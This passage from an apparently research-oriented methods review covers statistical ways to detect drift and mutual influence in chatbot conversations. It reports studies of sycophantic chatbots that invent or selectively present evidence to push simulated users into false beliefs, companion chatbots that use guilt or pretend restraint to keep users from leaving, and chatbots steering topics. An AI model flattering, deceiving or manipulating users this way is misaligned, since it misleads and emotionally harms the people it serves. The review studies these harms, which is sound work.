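The standard errors were between 0.01 and 0.03, so all four effects were clearly above zero. The two cross-lagged effects did not differ significantly. The chatbot's previous sentiment accounted for 46% of the explained variation in users' sentiment on positive topics and 69% on negative ones.

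These coefficients are weaker evidence of influence than their small standard errors suggest. The researchers used random effects where they could but did not fit an RI-CLPM. User and assistant both score low in conversations about hurt feelings and high in conversations about gratitude, so the shared topic could account for some of the coupling.

### Does a disturbance fade or grow?

Suppose, for illustration, that the four coefficients are true causal effects. A user then sends a message that is one point more negative than expected, and nothing else unusual happens. The equations give the following departures from each party's expected score:

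| Turns after the message | User | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −0.21 | −0.35 |
| 2 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| 4 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

The assistant picks up some of the negativity and passes part of it back, so the user recovers more slowly than through inertia alone. Even so, little remains after four turns. To find out whether any such system settles, researchers put the coefficients in a matrix and calculate its eigenvalues:

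$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.21 & 0.35 \\ 0.35 & 0.18 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest eigenvalue is about 0.55, so after the first turn or two, each departure is roughly 0.55 times as large as the one before. If the largest eigenvalue were above 1, a disturbance would grow. With these autoregressive effects, that would require cross-lagged effects above about 0.80 in both directions. At 0.85, the eigenvalue would be 1.045 and a disturbance would grow nearly sixfold in 40 turns. Scores on a 10-point scale can't grow like that for long, so the linear model would soon stop applying.

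A conversation in which disturbances fade can still change the user. Suppose that a developer makes the assistant's replies steadily more negative, by adding a push of one point at every turn. To find where the scores settle, set each party's score equal to its previous score:

$$y = 0.21y + 0.35x, \qquad x = 0.35y + 0.18x - 1$$

The user's resting level falls by about 0.67 points and the assistant's by 1.50. If the assistant did not respond to the user, the user's level would fall by only 0.54. Feedback therefore makes the user's drop about a quarter larger, even though the system is stable. For cumulative harm, this lasting shift may matter more than runaway growth, because an assistant with a small, constant bias could move a user to a new level and keep them there.

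The illustration is narrow because its conversations averaged about four exchanges and its score measured the sentiment of each message. A belief may fade far more slowly than a change of tone, and a loop that takes weeks to develop would not be visible in five minutes.

### Which message counts as the previous one?

Cross-lagged models come mostly from surveys that measure both variables at the same time. In a chat, the user and assistant alternate, so the assistant's reply, scored $X_{it}$, answers the user's message from the same turn, scored $Y_{it}$. Using $Y_{i,t-1}$ as the user's previous score would skip that message.

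Heffner and colleagues define the lag only as $t-1$, so it is unclear which message they used to predict the chatbot's sentiment. If they used the message the chatbot had just received, the second equation should have $Y_{it}$ in place of $Y_{i,t-1}$. With the same coefficients, the largest eigenvalue would then be about 0.42 instead of 0.55, so disturbances would fade faster. The effect of a lasting push on the user would still be 0.67, because the order of the messages stops mattering once the scores have settled.

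Whether researchers find any influence can also depend on the length of the lag. *The Dynamic and Reciprocal Relationship Between Problematic Internet Use and Loneliness* (2026) followed 753 Finnish adults over six surveys. When people's internet use was more problematic than usual, they were also lonelier than usual in the same survey, and the model results suggested influence in both directions. But neither predicted the other 6 or 12 months later. An effect that wears off within weeks would produce this pattern, as would a changing condition that affects both at once.

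Conversations with a chatbot can also have different effects on different timescales. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) studied 24 students who each had ten daily conversations with a voice assistant that remembered earlier ones. Students enjoyed a session more when the conversation felt natural and pleasant, but this did not predict how much they enjoyed the next session. When they felt the assistant remembered and understood them, they were more comfortable discussing personal matters the following day. The researchers tested 20 such links between ratings in a small group, so individual results need replication.

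Even a year of data may not show whether chatbot use increases loneliness or loneliness increases chatbot use. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Both effects could be real, but the analyses were exploratory and the results differed by questionnaire.

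### Attractors and hidden states

All the models so far assume that a reply has the same effect wherever the user starts. They also have only one resting level for each user, whereas a nonlinear model may have several.

An attractor is a state to which a system returns after a small disturbance. Suppose that a user's confidence in a false belief tends to settle at either 10 or 90 out of 100, with a tipping point at 50. A reply that lifts confidence from 10 to 40 has no lasting effect, because confidence falls back to 10. If the reply lifts it to 55 instead, confidence tends to keep rising toward 90 even without further encouragement from the assistant, so an average of the two cases would describe neither.

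A hidden Markov model represents sudden change more directly. It assumes that each user is in one of a few unobserved states, such as settled or distressed, and may switch at each turn. Researchers see only the message scores and estimate the states from them. Suppose a settled user has a 2% chance of becoming distressed at each turn and a distressed user has a 5% chance of settling again. A period of distress then lasts 20 turns on average.

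If 1,000 users all start settled, about 15% will be distressed after 10 turns and 27% after 40. The group's average distress rises smoothly, although individuals change abruptly. A growth curve fitted to the average would show a gradual drift that nobody experienced. Researchers can study the assistant's part by letting the chance of switching depend on its last reply. If a certain kind of reply raised the chance of becoming distressed from 2% to 4%, the long-run share of distressed users would rise from 29% to 44%.

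Some evidence for attractors comes from conversations between language models. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style. When two copies of one model debated, the responses moved towards a region typical of that model. When different models debated, their responses moved closer together. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence.

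The regions may overlap more than the term "attractor" suggests. Ko and Geiping's separation score divides the distance between a model's final responses and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own responses. They treat values above 1 as evidence of separation, but two equally varied models whose responses overlapped completely would score about 2. Half of the eight models scored below 2. Reaching a similar region each time is also weaker evidence of an attractor than returning to that region after a disturbance.

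Ko and Geiping also recount a case that Anthropic reported in 2025. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, more than 90% of their conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to near-wordless symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. That would be a loop with an eigenvalue above 1, at least until the conversation reached its extreme. People may respond differently, since they get bored, disagree and log off.

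### Sycophancy and false beliefs

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled how flattery could produce two attractors in a person's beliefs. A sycophantic chatbot favours replies that agree with the user. The simulated user, a set of equations rather than a language model, starts undecided between a true claim and a false one. After every reply, it updates its belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

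Each of the 100 rounds has four steps. The user states an opinion, choosing the false claim with a probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot privately receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of supporting the truth. It then reports one piece to the user. With probability $\pi$, it reports, or invents, whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated. Otherwise, it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully. Finally, the user updates their belief, assuming the chatbot is impartial.

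Each reply multiplies or divides the user's odds on the false claim by 1.5. An undecided user passes 99% confidence in it after receiving 12 more supporting replies than opposing ones. This rarely happens with an impartial chatbot, because most of the evidence supports the truth. Sycophancy makes it more likely, because a user who is 60% confident in the false claim will state it 60% of the time, and each sycophantic reply to that statement will support it.

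The settings imply that when $\pi$ is 0.8, the average pull is towards the false claim once the user's belief in it exceeds about 52.5%, and towards the truth below that tipping point. If $\pi$ is below about 0.17, the average pull is towards the truth whatever the user believes. A user can still end up believing the false claim after an unlucky run of replies.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of $\pi$ and counted how often users passed 99% confidence in the false claim. When $\pi$ was 1, half of the users did, and the other half became equally certain of the truth. The average belief would therefore have stayed near 50% while almost everyone moved to an extreme.

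The researchers also tried two remedies: stopping the chatbot from inventing evidence, and warning the user that it might be sycophantic. Each reduced the number of users who became convinced of the false claim. The table shows when this outcome was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

| Chatbot's evidence | User | Rates of sycophancy with more false conviction |
|---|---|---|
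| May be invented | Unaware | 0.1 and above |
| Always true | Unaware | 0.1 and above |
| May be invented | Warned | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Always true | Warned | 0.2 and above |

A chatbot that never says anything false can still mislead by choosing which facts to mention. Warned users did better against very sycophantic chatbots that invented evidence, because constant agreement made the sycophancy noticeable. They had more trouble detecting when a chatbot selectively presented true facts.

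To test whether feedback was responsible, the researchers compared the sycophantic chatbot with one that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion. Unaware users became convinced of the false claim less often with the random chatbot at every rate above zero. This is good evidence that feedback causes the harm within the model.

The simulations show that such a loop is possible, but they don't measure how common it is among people. Unlike real users, the simulated ones can't check other sources, talk to friends or lose interest. Chandra and colleagues describe the ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist. That seems too strong, since a stubborn person who barely changes their beliefs after any reply would resist better. Still, they mention two real users, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them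 but continued to spiral.

### Warning signs before a sudden shift

If a user can tip from one state to another, it would help to detect the danger beforehand. Some researchers look for critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as its current state becomes less stable. In the linear model, the largest eigenvalue rises towards 1. For a single score with constant random noise, the changes look like this:

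| Autoregressive effect | Turns for a disturbance to halve | Variance relative to the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |

Each score becomes more like the one before it (rising autocorrelation), and the scores vary more widely (rising variance). Researchers can check for both by calculating autocorrelation and variance over a moving window of recent scores.

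In EMA data, autocorrelation and variance in mood rose before depression returned in some people who were coming off antidepressants. Other people relapsed without a clear rise, and the same signals can appear in people who stay well. They are therefore interesting for research but a doubtful basis for an alarm.

Detecting the signals in chat logs would be harder still. Suppose a user's true autoregressive effect doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. With 40 turns before the change and 40 after it, the estimated difference would be 0.3 with a standard error of about 0.2, so researchers could easily miss the change. A steady trend in the scores or staying on one subject for longer also raises autocorrelation.

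Some shifts would give no warning. For example, a bereavement could push a stable person past a tipping point in a day. In the simulations of sycophancy, users start out undecided and close to the tipping point when $\pi$ is high, so they don't begin in a stable state.

Sumida and colleagues looked for abrupt changes in how students felt about their voice assistant. They defined a "crash" as a change between sessions that was more than one standard deviation below the average change, and a "surge" as one more than one standard deviation above it. Depending on the rating, crashes made up 9% to 17% of changes and surges 14% to 23%. These rates alone don't establish that there were real turning points, since about 16% of values in a bell curve fall more than one standard deviation below the average, and another 16% fall that far above it. Turning points are more plausible for enjoyment, because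 its changes included more extreme drops than a bell curve would produce.

Changes in a student's behaviour in earlier sessions predicted some crashes better than behaviour in the session itself. The researchers did not test for critical slowing down. They used 351 measures of speech, wording and movement from only 24 people, so some measures will appear to predict crashes just by chance.

### Does drift settle at an equilibrium?

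In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that drift levels off instead of building up without limit. They studied drift in models, not changes in people. In one task, models rewrote a passage over eight turns while receiving requests that conflicted with their original instructions. In another, models played customers of a shop or an airline. The researchers measured how far each model's word probabilities differed from those of GPT-4.1, which they used as the standard for staying on task.

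In the customer simulations, this divergence stayed within a fairly narrow range from early to late turns. Reminding the models of their goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced it by 6% to 12% on average. The narrow range is direct evidence that the models did not rapidly get worse, but it covers only about ten turns. *ContextEcho*, the study of long coding sessions described earlier, found that some models began to drift only after tens of steps.

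Dongre and colleagues also looked for a "restoring force" that pulls the divergence $D_t$ back to an equilibrium. They regressed each change on the current level:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t + \text{noise}$$

A negative $b$ means that high values tend to be followed by falls, and the estimated equilibrium is $-a/b$. The six estimates of $b$ ranged from −0.96 to −2.44. But pure noise around a constant level gives a $b$ of −1, because of regression to the mean. Four of the estimates were between −0.96 and −1.25, which is close to what noise alone would produce.

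The slope of −2.44 is also a problem because it implies an autoregressive effect, $1 + b$, of −1.44. Each departure from equilibrium would then lead to a larger one in the opposite direction, and the system would never settle. With only eight turns, the estimate is probably just imprecise.

A negative slope doesn't rule out steady drift. Suppose divergence rises each turn by a fifth of the standard deviation of its noise. Over eight turns, the expected slope would still be about −0.86, because the noise hides the trend. A better test would be to plot the level of divergence against turn number in conversations much longer than ten turns.

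## Is it drift, or the same topic continuing?

A user who spends an hour telling a chatbot about their father's death will keep using words like "funeral" and "miss", so their score for negative words will stay high whether or not the conversation is making them sadder. Conversations tend to stay on one subject (topic persistence), which keeps scores similar from turn to turn. A gradual change of topic can also produce a trend in the scores. If the user starts with questions about probate forms and slowly moves on to the death itself, the score will climb even if their grief stays the same.

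People's use of emotion words depends on what they are writing about, even when they are well. In *My Sadness*, healthy participants used more negative emotion words when writing about negative events from their own lives than when writing about positive or neutral ones. More specialised scores can also depend on topic. *AI Psychosis* acknowledges that its measure of delusion-related language may partly reflect the favourite topics of the online communities it came from.

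A shared topic also makes the user's and the assistant's scores move together. Suppose each party's messages score 6 on average when the subject is the death and 2 when it is paperwork, with random noise of standard deviation 1. The topic has a 10% chance of switching before each turn, and neither party influences the other. A regression of the user's score on both parties' previous scores would still give the assistant's last reply an effect of 0.36. This is almost the same as the 0.35 in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, the study that compared chatting with journaling. Giving each user their own intercept wouldn't remove the false effect, because the topic changes during the conversation.

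The resemblance doesn't mean the real estimate is an artefact. Heffner and colleagues also found that, within every assigned topic, users with a more positive overall tone got more positive replies, so the topic label can't explain all of the link. What people talk about could still explain more of the link than the label captures, since two people assigned "hurt feelings" may tell stories of very different severity.

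### Other patterns that resemble drift

Regression to the mean occurs when an unusually high or low score is followed by more ordinary ones. If user $i$ has a usual level of $\mu_i$ and a share $\phi$ of any departure carries over to the next turn, the expected score $k$ turns after the opening message is

$$E[Y_{i,1+k} \mid Y_{i1}] = \mu_i + \phi^k(Y_{i1} - \mu_i)$$

Suppose a user's usual distress is 4 out of 10 and $\phi = 0.5$. If they open the app on a bad night and their first message scores 8, the next three should average 6, 5 and 4.5, and the chatbot will seem to have calmed them down. If they start with "hi, quick question" and score 0, the next three should average 2, 3 and 3.5, which looks like harm. Many conversations start with a greeting, so researchers could easily find this kind of rise.

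Repeated questionnaires have a related problem called initial elevation, in which a whole group's first answers are higher than its later ones for no apparent reason. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* describes four studies that found this for negative moods, with small to medium effects, though it notes some conflicting evidence. *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* (Blozis, 2024) shows that the more extreme first reports can affect multilevel models, and recommends allowing for them in the design or analysis.

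The assistant's first turn can be unusual too. *Model vs. User* (2026) measured how strongly models expressed particular values over ten turns. One model's score fell from 2.10 on the first turn to between 0.1 and 0.4 on the second, then stayed in that range. Comparing the first turn with the last would suggest substantial drift, although almost all of the change happened between the first two turns. Researchers can check for this by refitting the slope without the first few turns, but this also discards any real effect of the first replies.

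A user may also imitate the assistant's vocabulary. If the chatbot keeps calling a quarrel "toxic", the user may adopt the word and score higher for negative emotion without feeling any worse about the quarrel. Chen and colleagues measured how closely users and GPT-4o matched each other's function words, and found that the growth in users' matching came only from pronouns such as "I" and "you". Users said "I" less as conversations went on, which brought them closer to GPT-4o because it rarely uses the word. But strangers in recorded phone calls also said "I" less as they talked, so part of the apparent imitation may be a change that happens in any conversation.

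Finally, an autocorrelated series, in which each score resembles the one before it, can wander up or down by chance for many turns. Such a series also contains much less information than its length suggests. With $n$ turns and a correlation of $\phi$ between neighbouring scores that shrinks to $\phi^k$ for scores $k$ turns apart, the effective sample size for the user's mean is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)\phi^k} \approx n\,\frac{1-\phi}{1+\phi}$$

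With 34 turns and $\phi = 0.8$, the exact formula gives an effective sample size of 4.3, and the approximation gives 3.8. The 34 messages therefore carry roughly as much information about the user's average as four independent messages would.

If a user's scores have no true trend, a correlation of 0.8 also makes the slope's real standard error about 2.4 times as large as with independent scores. In addition, ordinary regression underestimates how much the scores vary, because a short run of correlated scores stays fairly close to its own fitted line. As a result, it would find a significant trend in about half of such conversations instead of 5%. Across many users, these chance trends would largely cancel out in the average slope, but many of the users flagged as drifting would be false alarms.

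### Comparing messages on the same topic

The simplest remedy for topic persistence is to label the topic of each message and add the labels to the growth curve:

$$Y_{it} = b_{0i} + b_{1i}t + \sum_k \delta_k G_{kit} + e_{it}$$

The indicator $G_{kit}$ is 1 if the message is about topic $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\delta_k$ is how much higher or lower messages on topic $k$ score than those on a reference topic. The slope $b_{1i}$ now measures change among messages on the same topic.

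In this invented conversation, every message about paperwork scores 2 for distress and every message about the death scores 6.

| Turns | Messages about paperwork | Messages about the death | Average distress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 8 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 11–20 | 6 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 21–30 | 4 | 6 | 4.4 |
| 31–40 | 2 | 8 | 5.2 |

The average rises by 0.8 points every ten turns, or 2.4 points in all, but the slope within each topic is zero. The share of messages about the death rises by 60 percentage points, and multiplying 0.6 by the 4-point gap between the topics gives the whole 2.4-point rise.

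Analysts can also give each topic its own slope. Heffner's study supports this, since users' tone rose on negative topics and fell on positive ones. Estimating those slopes requires enough messages on each topic both early and late. If paperwork appears only in the first ten turns, analysts can't tell from the data how paperwork messages would have scored later.

The topic labels must not depend on the user's mood. If a language model labels a message "grief" because it sounds sad, the topic indicator will absorb the distress that researchers want to track. Researchers can reduce this risk by labelling topics from names and events, and by using a separate prompt to score distress.

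Broad labels cause a different problem, because someone can stay on a topic and become much more personal about it. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) scripted simulated conversations that separate topic from depth of disclosure. In their examples for one career conversation, the user goes from looking at product sketches to describing a tight chest and the fear of being exposed as a fraud, though both messages are about work. Kwok and colleagues note that in natural conversations, topic, depth, duration and the order of disclosures often change together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

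### Scoring the stance towards a claim

Researchers who study beliefs can avoid much of the problem by scoring what a user asserts about a specific claim. "I've read ten articles saying the moon landing was faked, and they're all rubbish" uses plenty of conspiracy vocabulary but rejects the theory. A judge that rates agreement with "the moon landing was faked" should give it a low score, and the score should stay low if the user keeps discussing the articles for another 30 turns without changing their mind.

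*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tracked stances in discussions of 50 controversial topics between 266 participants and language models. The participants' opinions barely shifted, while the models' stances changed more, which narrowed the gap between them. A researcher who measured only similarity could have wrongly concluded that the participants had moved toward the models' views.

This remedy assumes that researchers can name the claim in advance and that users mention it often enough for researchers to track their stance over time. Messages that take no stance should count as missing data, because treating them as neutral would make a firm believer seem to waver whenever they asked about something else. Stance scores are also of little use for measuring mood, which often isn't about any claim.

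### Swapping conversation partners

A shuffled-partner test pairs each user's messages with assistant replies from someone else's conversation, then compares these artificial pairs with the real ones. Any similarity within the artificial pairs can't come from interaction, because the two parties never talked to each other. The difference in similarity between the real and artificial pairs is the part specific to the conversation.

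In *Divergence in Dialogue*, Healey, Purver and Howes (2014) used this approach to test the popular idea that people copy each other's grammar. They analysed two collections of everyday British conversation, one with 92 speakers and one with 2,020. They compared each turn with the five before it, then repeated the comparison with turns drawn at random from other conversations. Even the random pairs shared some words and grammatical structures.

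People discussing the same topic have to repeat some words, and repeating a verb often means repeating the grammar around it. When Healey and colleagues adjusted for repeated words, speakers matched the grammar of the previous turn less often than expected by chance. Much of what looks like imitation in conversation may therefore come from sharing a topic.

The choice of artificial partners determines what the test rules out. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from conversations on any topic, so their results still include some similarity due to topic. In coding conversations, users' messages were 0.055 closer to their own assistant's replies than to random ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, but this gap did not grow. In the mixed group, which included casual chat and role-play, the gap was 0.018 and grew by 0.008 per turn. A shared task probably explains much of the constant gap in coding, but it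 is less likely to explain the growth, which was strongest where the constant gap was small.

Researchers can also match the artificial partners so that they come from similar situations. *Interpersonal Physiological Synchrony During Dyadic Joint Action Is Increased by Task Novelty* did this for the heartbeats of people working in pairs, because two people doing the same task may show similar changes without affecting each other. Each of its 13,260 artificial pairs came from the same task condition and session. A chat study could similarly pair a bereaved user's message at turn 20 with the reply that another bereaved user received at turn 19.

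Matching on topic assumes that two conversations with the same label are similar enough to swap. But one user may have lost a parent last week and the other a distant uncle in 1990. A real pair will then match better than an artificial one because both parties are discussing the same death. Even a perfect match would not show who is influencing whom, because the assistant writes each reply in response to the user. Researchers would still need to include the user's previous message in the model.

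### Surrogate series

If researchers have only one long conversation, they can compare it with artificial series that wander like the real one but contain no true trend or coupling. Shuffling the turns doesn't work, because it destroys the autocorrelation. In *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, Yuan and Shou (2022) simulated pairs of independent island populations, and tests based on shuffling gave significant correlations for 30% to 92% of the pairs.

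Phase randomisation is a better method. It breaks a series into sine waves, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them up again. The new series has the same autocorrelation as the original, but its peaks and troughs fall at different times. In Yuan and Shou's simulations, the false positive rate was 4% when the populations had settled around a stable level and 21% when they wandered without a fixed level.

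The method needs an extra step to test a slope, because a real trend would carry over into the surrogates and raise their autocorrelation. *Early-warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events in a high-resolution ice core record*, a study of ancient climate, fits a straight line with autocorrelated noise, removes any trend it finds and makes 10,000 surrogates from what is left. It then compares the original slope with the surrogates' slopes. In a 34-turn conversation, removing the line would also remove some of the chance wandering, so the surrogates would be a little too flat and the test would give too many false positives.

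In psychotherapy research, *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role‐Play Interaction* used 100 surrogates of each person's movement and bodily signals to test whether the pair were more in step than chance would produce. The choice of test matters, because common tests can give too many false positives. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* compared its own test with several common ones, and all the others exceeded a 5% false-positive rate in at least one system with stable statistical properties.

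Surrogates can rule out coincidence but not a shared topic. If two scores rise together because the conversation has turned to a death, the link between them is real and should pass the test. Researchers who want to rule out both also need topic-matched partners.

### Outcomes that should not move

Researchers can also measure something that the assistant could not plausibly change but that the same artefacts could affect. Suppose a study finds that users' distress scores rise over 40 turns. The researchers could ask the same judge to estimate each user's age from every message. A user's real age barely changes over 40 turns, so a steady rise in the estimates would suggest that the judge is responding to longer messages or accumulated context. To test for topic effects, the researchers could score how upset other people in the user's stories seem. If those scores rise as fast as the user's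 own distress scores, the subject matter has probably become darker.

With questionnaires, researchers could ask about a belief that never comes up in the conversation. If confidence in it rises as much as confidence in the belief under discussion, people may just be using the scale differently. A control outcome is only useful if the artefact affects it about as strongly as the main outcome. Flat age estimates would be reassuring about the judge in general, but they would be weak evidence against an error specific to distress.

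### Journals, fixed texts and human partners

A comparison group can share the chatbot group's topic and starting point without the chatbot's influence. In Heffner's study, people's first messages to the chatbot closely resembled the journal entries used for comparison, in both meaning and tone. Regression to the mean should therefore affect both groups in much the same way, as long as researchers measure them after the same amount of time. Heffner and colleagues did not measure them after the same amount of time.

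For some questions, reading a fixed text is a closer comparison. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), some participants discussed a dilemma with a chatbot, while others read a single prewritten response to the dilemma under the same "AI assistant" heading. The readers still got the topic and an AI's view of it, so a difference between randomly assigned groups would come from the back-and-forth. Every conversation began with the same preset message, so no one could start with an unusually extreme one.

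Comparisons with human conversation can show which changes are common to all dialogue, such as the declining use of "I". These comparisons are harder to interpret when the formats differ. The phone calls in Chen's study averaged 18 words per turn, while users' messages to GPT-4o averaged 324 because some people pasted in long documents. Written chats between people would be a better comparison.

### When the assistant chooses the topic

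All the topic adjustments above treat topic as a nuisance variable, but the assistant may be responsible for the change in topic. In the invented conversation about a death, perhaps the user wanted to finish the paperwork and the chatbot kept asking how they felt about their father. The assistant would then have raised the score by changing the topic, and none of that influence would appear in the within-topic slope, which is zero.

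Chatbots sometimes steer conversations in this way. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, studied 22 adults who talked for a month with a companion chatbot called Day. The researchers had given Day different strategies for different conversations, which the participants didn't know at first. One strategy was to stay on a subject and press for more about the person's feelings, which made some people feel pushed. Another was to change the subject abruptly, with messages such as "I'm getting bored, let's switch topics", which participants saw as the chatbot taking over the conversation.

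Steering towards emotional subjects may also increase model drift, since *The Assistant Axis* found more drift in therapy-like conversations. Adjusting for topic can hide benefits as well as harm, for example if a chatbot helps someone by leading them away from a subject they keep brooding over.

Fresh and Shin (2026) point out in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* that researchers can randomly assign people to a chatbot, but each person then helps produce the conversation. In their example, a therapist and an internet troll are both assigned to a rude chatbot, and the therapist calms things down while the troll escalates. Comparing conversations by how rude they turned out to be would therefore partly compare therapists with trolls, even though the assignment was random.

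The same thing can happen with topics. Suppose the most distressed 40% of users discuss the death with a neutral assistant, while a probing assistant gets the most distressed 80% to discuss it. Average distress is then lower in both of the probing assistant's groups, because its "death" group includes many people who are less upset and its "paperwork" group keeps only the calmest 20%. The probing assistant would seem better within both topics even if it had no effect on anyone's distress.

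### Reporting both estimates

Studies should report the estimates with and without adjustment for topic, because they measure different things. In another invented example, researchers randomly assign users to a probing or a neutral assistant, and the kind of sorting just described does not occur.

| Turns 31–40 | Probing assistant | Neutral assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of messages about the death | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
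| Average distress score, all messages | 5.2 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Average score, messages about the death | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Average score, messages about paperwork | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Random assignment alone justifies interpreting the unadjusted difference of 1.6 as the effect of being assigned the probing assistant on expressed distress, including any effect through the topic. The adjusted difference of zero suggests that the assistant did not change how distressed users sounded on a given topic. Interpreting that difference as causal also requires assuming that no unmeasured trait affects both which topic people discuss and how distressed they sound.

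A paper could report the result like this: "The probing assistant raised expressed distress by 1.6 points, and we found no difference within topics. It also doubled the share of messages about the death." Both estimates need confidence intervals, and the researchers should choose the topic categories before seeing the results.

Even the unadjusted estimate describes only what users express. Researchers could also ask everyone to rate their distress afterwards. The question would be the same whatever people discussed, so the ratings would need no correction for topic, and the unadjusted difference would estimate the assistant's total effect on reported distress.

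With ordinary chat logs, nobody has randomly assigned the assistant, so neither slope identifies its effect. Researchers can add a third estimate that adjusts only for the topic of the user's opening message. The user normally chooses that topic before the assistant replies, so this adjustment can't remove harm caused by the assistant's later steering. The adjustment doesn't work as well for companion apps in which the chatbot starts the conversation or remembers earlier ones. Recording who introduced each new topic also helps. If most moves towards the death followed a question from the assistant, the unadjusted slope deserves more attention than if the user kept returning to the subject unprompted.

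## What happens when conversations differ in length?

Suppose half of a chatbot's users score 0.2 for distress on every message and leave after turn 10, while the other half score 0.6 on every message and stay until turn 40. The average score is 0.4 for the first ten turns and 0.6 after that. A plot of the average against turn number would show distress rising by half, although nobody's distress has changed.

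Statisticians call an ending informative when the time people leave is related to their scores. Whether or not endings are informative, late turns in chat logs come from an unusual minority of conversations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that conversations in one public ChatGPT collection had a mean length of 7.5 exchanges and a median of 3. In another collection, the mean was 3.3 and the median 2.

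Length also affects simple averages. In the example, the average is 0.52 over all messages but 0.4 over users, because the distressed users write four times as many messages. *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative* explains that the first average describes a typical message and the second a typical person. To describe the typical person, analysts can weight each message by one over the number of messages its author wrote. *Review of methods for handling confounding by cluster and informative cluster size* covers this method.

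A growth curve works well for the opening example because every user's fitted line would be flat. It can also work when people leave because of scores already in the log, as long as the rest of the model is right. But suppose a reply upsets some users and they close the app without typing anything. The log contains only their calm messages, so the growth curve will treat them as calm people who happened to stop.

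### Why conversations end

A long conversation gives an assistant more chances to do harm, but harm can also make a conversation longer. Someone who is becoming convinced of a conspiracy may stay up all night discussing it. The assistant can prolong the conversation too. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) showed this in an experiment with 1,161 people. After 15 minutes of chat, each participant sent a goodbye and received a randomly assigned reply. People who got a polite farewell sent an average of 0.23 more messages, while those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.60.

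The extra messages can change the average mood of the late turns. In another version, the chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm and refused to let them go. In a sample of people who kept writing after that reply, about a third reacted with discomfort or hostility. If those people would otherwise have left, the chatbot has both lengthened the log and added angry messages to its end.

A conversation's length can depend on its emotional course even when nobody is trying to prolong it. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), people secretly played a customer-service chatbot and steered each conversation towards a positive, neutral or negative ending. The conversations steered towards a negative ending varied most in length, and some ran past 40 messages.

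Studying only conversations that reach turn 40 to avoid the problem can create a false effect. Suppose that 2,000 people use a neutral assistant and 2,000 use a flattering one, and that half of each group is distressed from the start. Neither assistant changes anyone's distress, but distress and flattery each make people more likely to continue the conversation.

| Assistant | Calm users who reach turn 40 | Distressed users who reach turn 40 | Share distressed at turn 40 |
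|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 100 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 80% |
| Flattering | 400 of 1,000 | 700 of 1,000 | 64% |

Among long conversations, flattery appears to reduce distress by 16 percentage points. This is because few people who weren't already distressed talk for long with the neutral assistant, but many do with the flattering one. Random assignment doesn't prevent this error, since the two groups were alike only at the start. Controlling for conversation length in a regression causes a similar error.

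### Nineteen users who reported harm

The largest close study of harmful conversations draws mostly on very long logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, analysed 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users. The users or their relatives had reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers recruited them through a survey and through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people emotionally harmed by AI. Some had already appeared in news stories. Where the model was known, about 81% of messages came from conversations with GPT-4o.

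The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067. One user supplied 31% of all the messages, while five users supplied a single conversation each.

The team read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for message content, covering sycophancy, romantic or platonic attachment, delusional content, mental health, and harm to oneself or others. Gemini 3 Flash then rated each message from 0 to 10 on every code that applied to its sender. Each rating used three preceding messages as context, so the amount of context did not grow with the conversation. For most codes, a rating of 7 or more counted as a match.

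To check these labels, human readers coded 560 messages, 20 for each code. Agreement between the model and the majority of readers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.566, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The readers' agreement with one another was similar, at 0.613 on a related measure. But the model had already flagged half of the 560 messages. Of the other 280, which were drawn at random, the model marked 49 as matches and the readers marked only 25, so many of the percentages below are probably too high.

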